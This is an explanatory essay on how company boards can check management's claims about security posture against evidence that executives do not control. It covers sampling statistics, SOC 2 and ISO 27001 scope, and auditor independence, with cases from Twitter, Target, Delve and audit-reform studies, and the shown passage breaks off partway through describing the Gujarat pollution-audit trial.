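# How boards can independently verify management claims about security posture

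## How security information reaches a board

A company's board independently verifies security claims by checking what executives tell it about security against evidence that those executives do not control. A security claim is a statement by management that could be true or false, such as that staff patch critical servers within a month or that only forty engineers can read customer records. Together, such claims give directors a picture of the company's security posture, meaning how well it can prevent, detect and recover from attacks at a given time. Directors need that picture because they oversee budgets, appoint the chief executive and answer to shareholders after a breach, but they can rarely form it themselves.

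Banks and nuclear operators have faced this difficulty for decades. Companies that build the most capable AI models now face it too. Their most valuable asset, the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), is a file that a thief can copy and run.

### Who sees what

Most directors of a large company work elsewhere and meet as a board several times a year, so they divide the detailed work among committees. An audit committee, usually made up of independent directors, oversees the accounts, the controls and the auditors. At many companies it also oversees security, while others give security to a risk or technology committee. Executives, led by the chief executive, run the company day to day. One of them, the security chief (usually titled chief information security officer, or CISO), runs the team that defends the company's systems. At some companies the security chief reports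 to the chief information officer, who runs the systems that the security team criticises.

The US National Association of Corporate Directors' *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026) says that the board oversees strategy and agrees with management how much risk to accept, while management runs the security programme, assesses the risks and reports back. The people who do the work therefore also write the account of it. Engineers see the systems directly, while the security chief sees what the engineers' tools and managers pass upward. The chief executive sees the security chief's version of that, alongside sales, hiring and lawsuits. A board committee sees written reports and can question whoever wrote them. The full board may see only the committee's summary, and the law generally lets directors rely in good faith on what officers tell them.

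Boards also have little time for security information. Touhill (2026), in *Example Cybersecurity Board Reporting*, a template in the NACD handbook, proposes a two-page memo with a dashboard for every board meeting, a one-page sheet within 24 hours of management deciding that an incident is material, and a thirty-minute workshop each quarter, which adds up to two hours of workshops a year.

### One unpatched server

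In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an engineer scans the network and finds that a billing server runs software with a critical flaw that attackers already know how to use. When she writes a ticket, she knows much more than the scan results show. The server can reach the customer database, the vendor's fix breaks the invoicing program, the billing team has twice refused to take the system down, and the flaw has been open for seventy days.

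Her manager has several hundred tickets. The tracking tool has fields for severity, age and status, and the manager sets this ticket's status to "exception approved" until the end of the quarter because billing's concern about the invoices is reasonable. The path to the customer database is described in a comment that no report extracts, so the most alarming fact in the case goes no further than the manager.

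The security chief receives monthly totals. The company has 400 open critical vulnerabilities and 12 are more than thirty days old, which makes 3%. The server's identity has now gone. The security chief could get it back with one phone call, but nothing about 3% prompts the call. (If the company leaves approved exceptions out of its overdue count, as it might, the server is not even among the 12.)

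When the security chief briefs the chief executive, the 3% appears as a green square on a chart. Self-interest can also affect this briefing, since the security chief wants next year's budget and the chief executive wants a calm board meeting. If the security chief reports through the chief information officer, the information also passes through the head of the department that left the server unpatched. The board paper then has a single row showing that 3% of critical vulnerabilities are over thirty days old, against a target of below 5%, and that the figure is improving, so a director who reads it has no reason to ask about billing.

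Each person in this chain shortened the message for a decent reason, and nobody lied. NACD itself warns against giving directors too much data. The problem is the choice of statistic, because an attacker needs only one server and a percentage lumps that server in with 399 less serious problems. Directors seem to sense that something is missing. In NACD's 2025 surveys, 43% of public-company directors and 56% of private-company directors called better cyber-risk reporting from management "very" or "extremely" important for the coming year.

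### Why a board paper can be wrong

If a row in the board's security report is misleading, one explanation is that management does not know it is wrong. For example, the scanner may cover only the machines on its list, and nobody listed the billing server. Harder questions from directors or a private conversation will not help, because the security chief will sincerely give the wrong answer. A direct examination by someone who does not start from management's list can find the gap, such as a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) in which the testers are free to search for forgotten machines.

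Softening is different because someone inside the company does know about the problem. The engineer wrote "seventy days, route to customer data", but the board paper shows a green square. Directors can check for this by having a reported figure traced back to the raw records, as internal audit might do, or by speaking to the security chief without the chief executive in the room. NACD advises boards to make clear that they will not punish bad news, and suggests asking whether reports pass through a chief information officer or another senior leader first. A penetration test is less useful against softening than it looks, because the tester's report can be edited just as the engineer's ticket was, so directors would have to read it in the tester's own words.

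When executives knowingly hide a security problem from directors, they can steer any check for which they choose the scope, the documents or the people to interview. Directors can still learn of the problem from an examiner who reports to them and has the right to see everything, a regulator who can compel documents, or an employee who goes around management through a whistleblower channel, because executives cannot steer these checks.

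The board cannot tell these cases apart, because the paper it receives shows 3% in every one. The cases also overlap. An executive who suspects that a count would come out badly can choose not to commission it, and can then truthfully say that no such figure exists.

### What a board report contains

Touhill, director of the CERT Division, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University, gives targets for most of the numbers in the template. The right-hand column below shows the source of each figure.

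| Entry | Content or target | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Top five risks by likelihood and impact | Management's judgement |
| Multi-factor login | Over 98% of critical assets | Management's own; it also decides which assets are critical |
| Detection and recovery | Average time for each | Management's own; attacks that nobody noticed do not count |
| Old vulnerabilities | Under 5% of critical ones older than 30 days | Management's own; depends on what the scanner reaches |
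| Suppliers | Over 90% with security terms in their contracts; over 90% with a current SOC 2 Type 2 report | Management's count, though outside auditors write the SOC 2 reports on suppliers' controls |
| Phishing | Staff click rate under 2% | Management's own, normally from test emails |
| Sensitive data | Over 95% on an inventory, by type | Management's own, as a share of the data it knows about |
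| Outside data processors | Over 90% with a current security assessment | Management's count |
| Incidents | Cause, impact, recovery, regulatory filings | Management's account |
| Compliance | Status against laws and standards | Management's account, sometimes with an outside certificate behind it |
| Assurance | Audit findings, penetration test results, insurance | Auditors, testers and insurers, in management's summary |
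| Outlook | Plans, budget requests, peer comparison, new threats | Management's proposals and choice of peers |

Apart from the suppliers' SOC 2 reports, only one of the twelve rows regularly includes evidence from people outside the chain of command, and management writes up that row too. Several of the other figures have the same weakness as the unpatched server example, because management sets the denominator. A company can reach 98% on multi-factor login by protecting more machines or by classifying fewer of them as critical.

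NACD also encourages management to convert technical measures into money. This makes risks easier to compare, but it adds a layer of estimates. If the security team puts the yearly chance of a breach through the billing system at 2% and the cost at $50 million, the expected yearly loss is $1 million. At 10%, it is $5 million. Directors see the dollar figure, and they cannot challenge it unless they ask for the probability behind it. NACD suggests asking whether anyone independent has validated the model.

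Several questions in the NACD handbook direct boards to look beyond management. NACD tells directors to "trust but verify" and suggests that boards retain their own experts and ask how they confirm that reports on security posture are accurate. Its suggested methods are less strict than the slogan, however. Directors are to validate management's information with objective benchmarks, performance dashboards and third-party intelligence, but in most companies management produces the dashboard. Security chiefs wrote much of the handbook, which probably explains why it is realistic about metrics and also readily assumes that whoever fills in the template does so accurately.

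Compliance entries need particular care. A Harvard Business Review article (2026) warns boards against equating regulatory compliance with strong security. It advises directors to concentrate on choosing and overseeing a strong security executive instead of becoming technical experts themselves. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't address what directors should do when that executive and the chief executive give them different accounts.

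### Twitter, 2021–22

Twitter's directors ended up in roughly that position. After teenagers broke into employees' accounts in 2020 and hijacked the profiles of Barack Obama and Joe Biden, among others, the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, recruited Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by "Mudge", to overhaul security. Zatko joined the executive team in November 2020. Dorsey stepped down a year later, and his successor, Parag Agrawal, fired Zatko in January 2022. Zatko's disclosure to the US authorities became public that August. He testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in September, and the committee published the disclosure, with more than forty exhibits, on its page for the hearing, *Data Security at Risk* (2022).

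Zatko's central charge about the board was that Twitter executives had tried to hide security problems from it (CNN, 2022). He also alleged that he had been pressured to misrepresent data to create an impression of progress (CNN, 2022). He testified at a hearing that Twitter's leaders were misleading the public, lawmakers, regulators and their own board (Hendrix, 2022). He said this happened because key leaders lacked the competence to understand the problem and because their pay rewarded them for putting profit ahead of security.

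Much of Zatko's testimony, though, suggests that Twitter did not know the state of its own security. He told the senators that it had no proper central logging, so thousands of failed attempts to reach internal systems went unnoticed every week. Engineers ran a study on their own initiative and found that Twitter understood only about 20% of the data it held: why it had the data, how staff should use it and when to delete it. Touhill's template sets a target of 95% for sensitive data. The two figures measure slightly different things, but that is unlikely to account for so large a gap. According to *Questions for the Record* (Zatko, 2022), his written answers to senators, Twitter took its first formal measurements of the problem only after he arrived. Before then, management could not have given the board a reliable figure.

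By late 2021, executives' ignorance no longer explained much. Zatko wrote that he showed these numbers to the executive team at almost every meeting, and that several colleagues replied that they already knew of the problem but would not commit the resources to fix it. He described a culture that "encouraged glossing over problems". By his account, Twitter's reporting went through all the ways a report can go wrong, and a director reading the board papers could not have told when one replaced another.

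Another part of the testimony complicates the charge of concealment. Senator Mike Lee read out material from the disclosure in which Twitter's chief privacy officer and its head of privacy engineering had told the board in late 2021 that every new employee could reach data the job did not require, and that the company was "at risk of inappropriate access or use of data". When Lee asked what the directors did, Zatko answered that they had heard it before and had ordered no change. He had also sent the board's risk subcommittee a paper on the most critical problems. Executives may have misled directors on some points while the directors ignored plain warnings on others. But on staff access, at least, accurate information did reach the board, and better verification alone would not have helped because the directors did not act on it.

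Twitter rejected Zatko's account. A company spokesperson, quoted in *The Trusted Professional*, said he was fired for "poor performance and leadership" and accused him of opportunism. According to *Columbia Journalism Review*'s summary of *Washington Post* reporting, the company called his allegations "riddled with inaccuracies" and said it had tightened security since 2020. A person familiar with Zatko's time at Twitter told the *Post* that the company had investigated his claims while he was there and found them without merit. That finding carries limited weight, because a company's inquiry into its own executives is another management claim unless the investigators answered to the directors. Twitter told CNN that engineering and product staff could enter the production environment, the live system with real user data, if they had a specific business justification. Zatko had testified that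 engineers, about half the workforce, received some access by default. Agrawal declined to appear at the hearing, citing Twitter's litigation with Elon Musk over the sale of the company.

These proceedings did not establish which side was right. Fortune (2022) noted the day after the hearing that Zatko had produced no "smoking gun" evidence that executives deliberately deceived regulators, that much of his case rested on second-hand knowledge or opinion, and that parts of the public complaint were redacted. Investors sued Twitter, Dorsey, Agrawal and two other executives on the day of the hearing, in *William Baker v. Twitter, Inc. et al*. The judge criticised their rambling complaint in August 2023 but let them refile some of the claims, according to Law360's page on the case. In March 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the case for good on motions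 to dismiss, a stage at which a judge decides whether the complaint makes out a legal claim and hears no witnesses.

An independent reviewer could, in principle, have easily settled the dispute over access by pulling the list of accounts able to enter the production environment, sampling fifty, and looking for the business justification for each. Neither the hearing nor the lawsuit produced such a count.

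## What it takes to verify a security claim

Counting accounts could have settled the dispute at Twitter because the company's claim about business justifications was specific enough to disprove. Executives often tell directors something vaguer, such as "we take access control very seriously". Reviewers can't verify that statement because no count could contradict it.

### Claims, evidence and assurance

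*Conformity assessment* (2022), from the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality, reprints an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard word for word. Under that standard, a claim should be clearly identifiable, and a reviewer should be able to evaluate it consistently against stated requirements. The claim "Staff patch critical servers within a month" meets these criteria once someone has defined "critical".

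Evidence for a claim is something that would probably look different if the claim were false. A server's own record of its updates is good evidence about patching, but a green square on a board's chart is poor evidence because it would stay green even if a billing server had dropped off the list of machines being scanned.

To verify a security claim, a board needs evidence that the person making the claim does not control. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines verification as the confirmation of truthfulness through objective evidence. This definition is looser than the one a board needs because it allows a company to verify its own claims. ISO calls this first-party activity, even when an outside consultant does the work under the company's control. The definition is also tighter in one respect, because it covers only events that have already occurred and results that have already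 been obtained. For claims about future use, ISO uses the term validation, which confirms only that a claim is plausible.

Assurance is a reasoned opinion on how far someone can rely on a claim they cannot check themselves. According to *Definitions of Terms*, an appendix to an accountants' manual, a practitioner doing what US accountants call an examination gathers enough evidence for "reasonable assurance", which is high but never absolute. A lighter engagement gives limited assurance.

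Attestation means formally issuing a statement, after a review, that the requirements have been shown to be met. Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), an entry in the electrical industry's official dictionary, adds that this statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) describes certification as attestation by a third party. A certificate is normally valid for a fixed period.

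The scan result for the billing server is evidence. An internal auditor who finds the server without using management's list and reads its update record is doing verification, and here she finds that the claim of monthly patching is false. Her written opinion to the audit committee gives the directors assurance. A letter signed by the chief executive stating that the company meets its patching standard is attestation, which can be given without any verification. An outside firm can also give assurance after doing little more than questioning the security chief, so directors should always ask what checking an opinion is based on.

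### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose a company wants to stop former employees from getting back into its systems. Management could make any of four claims about this, and each needs different evidence.

Management may claim that a policy exists, such as a written rule that managers close a departing employee's accounts within a day. A reviewer can verify this in ten minutes by reading the document and checking who approved it and when, but she learns only what the company intends.

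*The control is well designed.* When the personnel department records a departure, the login system automatically closes that person's accounts. The reviewer has to trace how the record reaches the login system and look for ways around the control. Contractors may not be in the personnel system, and engineers may know shared passwords that still work after their own accounts are closed. She needs technical judgement and a clear idea of what the control is supposed to stop. Following one real departure through the system shows that the mechanism exists, but not that it works every time.

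*The control operated effectively over a period.* For example, management may claim that the system closed every leaver's accounts within a day between January and June. To verify this, the reviewer needs a complete list of leavers, preferably from payroll, because the security team's list will omit anyone the team forgot. She then compares each leaving date with the login system's own record of when the account closed, for all leavers or a random sample.

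Management may claim that a particular kind of attacker would fail, for example that a dismissed engineer with a grudge could not get back in. Testers can check this by trying to get in with what such a person would have, such as remembered passwords and the phone numbers of former colleagues. If they fail, that shows only that their own attempt did not work. The claim is a prediction about other people, so in ISO's terms a reviewer can validate it but never fully verify it.

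Most of the evidence that reaches a board supports one of the weaker claims, and directors naturally take it as support for the strongest. The order of the claims isn't perfectly strict, since a company with no written policy might still keep its former staff out. But a perfect record of operation is worth little if the control's design left out contractors.

### "Our model weights are safe from organised criminal groups"

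An AI developer's security chief might tell the directors that the company's model weights are safe from a named attacker. None of the main terms in that claim has a fixed meaning yet. "Model weights" could mean the released model or every partly trained version on a research machine. "Safe" could mean protected from theft alone, or also from criminals who lock the files and demand a ransom. The table, which uses invented figures, breaks the claim into parts that someone could check.

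| Part | Checkable version | Evidence outside the security chief's control |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Complete copies of three named models exist in nine places and nowhere else | A search of all storage for files of that size, starting from cloud bills |
| Readers | Forty engineers and twelve automated accounts can read them | Permission lists that the reviewer pulls from each of the nine places |
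| Approval | Someone outside the requester's team approved every grant of access since January | Every grant in the login system's records, matched to an approval |
| Copying out | One person acting alone cannot move a file of that size out of the company | A tester with an engineer's access tries it with a dummy file |
| Noticing | Monitoring staff respond to an attempt within an hour | An unannounced attempt, which the tester times |
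| Attacker | The group has $2 million, six months and one bribed employee | Police and industry reports of what such groups have done elsewhere |

A true claim can most easily be useless in the attacker row, because management and the board may have different attackers in mind. Published security levels for model weights sort attackers by resources and skill for this reason. If the security chief means criminals who send phishing emails and a director means criminals who pay an engineer's gambling debts, both can leave the meeting satisfied. Executives are most likely to get the location row wrong in good faith, because researchers copy files to wherever they need them, and the cloud company that hosts the files may hold backups.

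All six parts of the claim also have to be true at once. If a director is 90% sure of each, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all six are true is about 53% (0.9^6).

A careful security chief would say that in May, testers who started with an engineer's stolen laptop spent six weeks trying to copy a dummy file out of each of the nine places, and failed. Because this claim describes an event, someone else can confirm it from the testers' notes.

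### What a clean sample shows

Reviewers usually check whether a control operated over a period by looking at a sample. A sample with no failures does not prove that the control never fails. For example, a reviewer might pick 25 grants of access at random from the year's records and find a proper approval behind every one, while other grants that year lacked approval.

If the control really fails at a rate *p*, each randomly chosen item passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* items pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, reviewers ask how high *p* could be before a clean sample would be a real surprise, with a chance of only 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

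*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a random sample of 25 items contains no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 11%. With no failures, the limit is about 5% for 60 items and about 1% for 300. One failure among the 25 would raise the limit to about 18%. If a reviewer had sampled 50 accounts at Twitter and found all of them in order, the result would still have been compatible with about 5.8% of accounts being unjustified.

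These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may well be zero. Whether the limit is tolerable depends on how much harm one failure can do. If 5% of expense claims lack a receipt, the company loses a little money. But a thief needs only one engineer's account to copy model weights. To show by sampling that fewer than one account in a thousand is improper, a reviewer would need to check nearly 3,000 accounts and find no improper ones. Only 52 accounts can read the weights, so it is far easier to check them all. Access rights are recorded on computers, so a reviewer seldom has a good reason to sample them.

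The formula also assumes that the reviewer drew at random from a complete list and never mistook a bad approval for a good one. If management supplied the list, a clean sample is evidence only about the items on it, not about any that management left off.

### What a clean test shows

A penetration test that finds nothing works in a similar way, but what directors believed beforehand also matters. The following numbers are illustrative and were not measured at any real company.

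Suppose 50 of 100 companies have a way in that an attacker could use, and each of the 100 hires testers who would find such a way in 80% of the time. The testers find 40 of the 50 and miss 10. The other 50 companies also get clean results, so 10 of the 60 companies with clean results are open to attack. A director who began with even odds should therefore still put the chance of a way in at about 17% after a clean test.

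If management leaves half the systems out of scope, and a weakness is equally likely to be in either half, the testers can reach only 25 of the 50 weaknesses, and they find 20. Of the 80 companies that get clean results, 30 are open to attack, or about 38%. The percentage is the same if testers examine everything but half of the bad findings never reach the directors, because the testers find 40 weaknesses and the boards hear of only 20. If both happen, the figure is 44%. That is close to the 50% of all companies that are open to attack, so the directors learn almost nothing from the test.

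Hiring better testers does not fix this. If management limits perfect testers to half the systems, there is still a 33% chance that a way in remains, twice the chance with ordinary testers who can test every system and report everything. A board that wants more from its testing budget should therefore check what the testers are allowed to test and how their findings reach it before it considers their credentials.

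The director's starting estimate matters just as much. At a company that has never measured its own weaknesses, a director might reasonably start with a 90% chance that a serious one exists, and a clean result from a full-scope test would lower that only to about 64%.

### What SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates cover

Boards more often receive documents from accountants and certification bodies. The most common in the United States is the SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines a company that handles other people's data, such as a cloud provider. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and in October 2026 it opened a consultation on changing them (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

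In a Type 1 audit report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether, on a particular date, management's description of its system was fair and its controls were well designed. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often several months to a year, and lists the tests and their results. Only a Type 2 report therefore supports a claim about how the controls operated. The auditor does not give an opinion in either report on whether the controls would stop a particular attacker.

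Management decides much of what the auditor examines. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a table on the US Department of Labor's website, a SOC 2 examination generally covers a system, not the whole company. Management writes the description of that system and a formal assertion about it, and can choose to leave out its suppliers' controls. Hicks and Dettloff (2025), in *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report*, advise companies to revisit their scope so that the report is most useful to its readers. That is sound advice for a company selling to customers, but a scope chosen for customers may omit systems that matter to directors. For example, an AI developer could have a clean Type 2 report that covers the service through which customers query its models but not the research machines that store the weights.

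SOC 2 reports are written for readers who know the system, chiefly customers and business partners. The AICPA's SOC for Cybersecurity report is written for readers who include directors. It normally covers the whole company's security programme, and management has to describe the controls that suppliers operate as well as its own. However, the report contains the auditor's opinion without the list of tests and results that comes with a SOC 2 Type 2 report, so a board that commissions one should ask the auditor for that detail separately.

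ISO/IEC 27001 is the international counterpart, and a certificate under it is a claim about a company's management system, the routine by which it identifies security risks and chooses controls to deal with them. The standard lists 93 controls, according to ISO, ranging from staff policies to cryptography. Companies do not have to adopt them all, but each must produce a Statement of Applicability recording which ones it applies and why it left out the rest. Certificates come from outside certification bodies, such as NSF and DNV, rather than from ISO. NSF's *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System* explains that the company decides what the certificate covers, and DNV's *ISO/IEC 27001 Certification* notes that it can limit the scope to defined areas.

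NVISO's *Reviewing an ISO 27001 certificate* (2020) advises customers to check the certificate's current status, its scope, the Statement of Applicability and the key third parties. Directors can check their own company's certificate the same way. If the scope statement reads "customer support operations, Dublin office", the certificate is not evidence that the company's servers in Virginia are secure, however rigorous the certification body was.

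Auditors' checks also vary in quality. An auditor can ask a manager whether a control works, watch it work, or test it independently, and asking provides the weakest evidence. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* warns that rushed or heavily automated SOC 2 reports may rely too much on managers' answers. When that happens, the report repeats management's claim without independently verifying it. The Journal advises companies to ask how an auditor will sample and what the examination covers. It also notes that SOC 2 examinations don't use the term "compliance", which vendors promise in weeks or even hours.

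### Target, 2013

Target's chief financial officer, Mulligan, told the Senate in written answers that the security firm Trustwave had certified the US retailer as compliant with the payment-card industry's data security standard on 20 September 2013. That November and December, criminals stole some 40 million card numbers from the company. They also took personal information on up to 70 million customers, according to *The Target Data Breach* (Weiss and Miller, 2014), a Congressional Research Service report. A Senate committee concluded that Target had missed opportunities to prevent the theft.

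Days after the breach, Target hired security experts at Verizon to probe its network. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) later published their confidential findings that nothing stopped someone inside the network from gaining direct and complete access to every cash register in every store. Verizon tested the network only three months after the certificate was issued, and a company seldom rebuilds its whole network that quickly, so the weakness was very probably already there when Trustwave signed.

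Both documents could exist partly because they covered different things. An assessor confirms that a company meets the requirements listed in the payment-card standard. The standard does not require a retailer to isolate its card systems, but if they aren't isolated, the assessment covers the whole network. Verizon's testers tried to do what a thief would do. If a director had asked in October 2013 whether Target met the standard, the certificate would have been a reasonable answer. It was a poor answer to whether a criminal who got one foothold in the network could reach the tills, which three days of hostile testing might have settled.

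The assessor may also have been lax. *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014), a news report, found that Trustwave had given clean reviews to at least six other companies that later suffered breaches, including the payment processor Heartland. Trustwave served many large companies, and without knowing how many of them avoided a breach, we can't tell whether its clean reviews were less reliable than a competitor's. The cases do show that a clean review does not rule out a serious breach.

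### Delve, 2025–26

Trustwave at least carried out an assessment. Customers of Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, allegedly received reports that involved hardly any testing. The allegation comes from *Delve*, written under the name deepdelver by an anonymous employee of one of the company's clients. According to Digital Today, Delve's founder denied the allegations and offered customers free retesting and re-audits.

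The evidence is a publicly accessible spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft reports. Deepdelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them and found the same sentence about scanning devices in 493. This alone proves little, because the sentence is in the section where a company describes its own system, and software vendors commonly supply template wording for that section. The auditor's sections are harder to explain. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the client had filled in a description of its business. In all 259 Type 2 reports, the auditor recorded that the same four controls could not be tested. One was the deletion of a departing customer's data, which the auditor said could not be tested because no customer had left. Even if 95% of companies lost no customers during an audit period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be less than one in 500,000.

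Delve told one client that the drafts were only a starting point. Deepdelver replies that the final versions it compared differed from the drafts only in the auditor's signature. No published ruling by a court or regulator addresses any of this. The AICPA says on its page about these reports, *System and Organization Controls*, that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor.

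LiteLLM, a Delve customer, makes software that passes requests to AI models from different companies. Its website advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification, according to TechInformed. In March 2026 its open-source version was exposed to malware that steals passwords and other credentials, and the company soon dropped Delve. The attack does not prove that the certificates were false, since companies with honest certificates are breached too. The chief executive announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* (Dholakia) that the company would seek both certifications again with another vendor and was looking for independent auditors.

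A board that held only its own report could not have seen the pattern, because each report looked normal until somebody compared hundreds of them. The AICPA has since applied the same lesson to the accountants who review other firms' work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who see warning signs should pull several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, and compare them, because a single file is often not enough. Identical sample sizes and tests across different clients mean that the work fails professional standards. A board can make a smaller comparison by asking its auditor for two redacted reports on other clients. It can also ask which tests the auditor added because of something particular to the company.

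## What makes a verifier independent of management

Target hired Trustwave, and Delve's customers hired Delve, so the companies that wanted clean reports were also paying for them. Most security reviews work this way. Such a report can still be accurate, but directors who rely on one need to know how much power management had over it. They can find out by asking six questions.

| Question | What an executive could do with this power |
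|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier? | Hire a firm known for clean reports |
| Who sets the scope? | Leave out the billing system |
| Who pays? | Hint that next year's contract depends on this year's findings |
| Who grants access? | Hold back the passwords until three days of a two-week test remain |
| Who receives the unedited findings? | Turn "seventy days, route to customer data" into a green square |
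| Who can dismiss the verifier? | End the work in the week it becomes awkward |

An executive might do none of this, or might have a good reason for some of it, since testers sometimes crash invoicing programs. A verifier is independent of management to the extent that the people whose claims it tests lack these powers.

A verifier's independence depends on its scope and access as well as its reporting line, meaning who receives its findings and who can appoint, pay or dismiss it. Boards tend to think first of the reporting line, but a test of half the systems can mislead directors even when the tester answers only to them.

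### Independence, competence and distance

A verifier is independent of management when they don't depend on the executives whose claims they check, and working for another firm doesn't ensure this. A consultant whom the security chief hires every year depends on the security chief for next year's fee. An internal auditor may not depend on the security chief at all if the audit committee appoints and pays them. Independence also doesn't guarantee competence, since a retired judge with no technical training could be wholly independent of a company's executives and still be unable to tell whether its access rules work.

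The auditors who reviewed Italian towns' budgets were outside professionals, but they lacked independence because mayors chose them. A 2011 reform replaced the mayors' choice with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched. Before the reform, 57% of auditors won a second term, 31% lived in the town they audited, and about 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards all three figures were about 1% or lower.

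Towns with a randomly drawn auditor increased their net budget surplus by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax. The effect was stronger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and so could still be reappointed. In a later version of the study, Vannutelli reports that the gains were largest where mayors were most likely to have captured their auditors, and that they increased with the new auditors' expertise.

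### Why directors need evidence that executives do not control

Boards need an independent verifier partly because directors can't observe controls directly. They can't, for example, watch a login system close accounts. A director who once ran security elsewhere will ask better questions, which helps when the executives know the answers, but otherwise she has only the same slides as the other directors.

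Executives' accounts of security may also be biased or uninformed, as the billing server case showed. The usual objection to checking them is that open distrust makes a security chief less candid. This is a serious drawback, because an executive who brings a problem to the directors early is more valuable than most audits.

Some evidence suggests that people hold back when they fear how others will use what they write. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed 69 lawyers, breach investigators, insurers and others, and found that lawyers keep findings off paper when an opponent might later use them in court. A security chief might still welcome a check, because investigators in the same study said that technical teams struggle to get money from senior managers without an outsider's written recommendation. Much probably depends on whether checks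 are routine, since sending in testers the week after a bad meeting accuses the security chief in a way that checking the same few claims every year, whoever holds the job, does not.

If executives can select, narrow or edit the evidence, it will reflect their bias. A security chief who sincerely believes that the billing system is harmless may leave it out of a consultant's test, and the directors then receive an outside report that relies on that untested belief.

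Verifiers always depend on management's cooperation, because someone has to create their accounts and explain the network. But the board can keep management from using that cooperation to control the work. It can grant the right of access in writing before the work starts, and ask the verifier to list every request that management refused or delayed, so that a refusal becomes a finding. The verifier can also get some evidence without the security team's help, such as payroll's list of leavers or a cloud provider's invoices. An executive who is determined to hide a system may still succeed, but she will have to deceive more people.

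Directors therefore need at least one source of evidence that executives do not control. They do not need one for every claim, and they do not have to disbelieve management.

The best argument against relying on outsiders alone is that they know less than insiders. A tester with two weeks won't find a warning in the comments of an old ticket. Vannutelli accepts that letting the audited party choose its auditor can reduce such gaps in knowledge, but in small Italian towns the gains came largely from auditors who had as much general accounting experience as their predecessors and were new only to municipal work. A verifier only has to find out whether a particular claim is true, and she can ask the company's engineers where to look, so she doesn't have to understand the company better than they do.

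Checking also takes fees and the time of engineers who could be fixing things. A board can limit both by checking only the few claims that would do the most harm if they were false. Comparing 52 accounts with their approvals would perhaps take a few days.

### How US law protects the auditors of company accounts

Directors have the same difficulty verifying the company's accounts, and Congress dealt with it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act makes a listed company's audit committee, rather than its management, directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the outside auditor, and for settling disagreements between the auditor and management about financial reporting. The auditor reports directly to the committee, whose members may not take consulting fees from the company or be affiliated with it. The committee can hire its own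 lawyers and other advisers, and the company must provide whatever funding the committee decides is appropriate. Stock exchanges must refuse to list companies that don't comply.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's version of the rule, in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, also makes the committee responsible for retaining the auditor, so management cannot dismiss an awkward auditor on its own. Professional standards set much of the audit's scope. The auditor's access still depends partly on management, but the auditor must give the committee its important written exchanges with management, including the list of differences that management left uncorrected, so directors can see where the two disagreed as well as the agreed result.

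Auditors can also take some matters to the Commission when the board fails to act. If an auditor concludes that an illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, and neither management nor the directors take proper action, the auditor may have to report this formally to the board. The company then has one business day to notify the Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the Commission its report, whether or not it resigns.

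Security reviews have few of these protections by default. At a listed company, an audit committee that oversees security could use its broad right to hire advisers to engage a penetration tester at the company's expense. The Act does not give risk or technology committees the same right, so if one of these oversees security, the board has to write the power into the committee's charter. The Commission's rule also makes the audit committee responsible for "other audit, review or attest services" by registered accounting firms. On its face, that could include a SOC 2 examination, but not a test by a security company. The listing rules do not cover private companies.

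### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice of auditor from management to the board's audit committee, but the company still pays the auditor. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of such a rule. Only the partners in charge of an audit have to rotate, after five years.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when companies can no longer choose their auditors. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, for which auditors measure emissions in three seasons and report to the state regulator. Plants in the trial's category hired and paid private audit firms. Under safeguards set by the High Court, an audit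 team could take on at most 15 plants, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their certification. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a textile plant, the most common type, so some auditors were almost certainly skipping measurements.

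The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees a plant in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The researchers called these repeats backchecks.
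- In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees a plant, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

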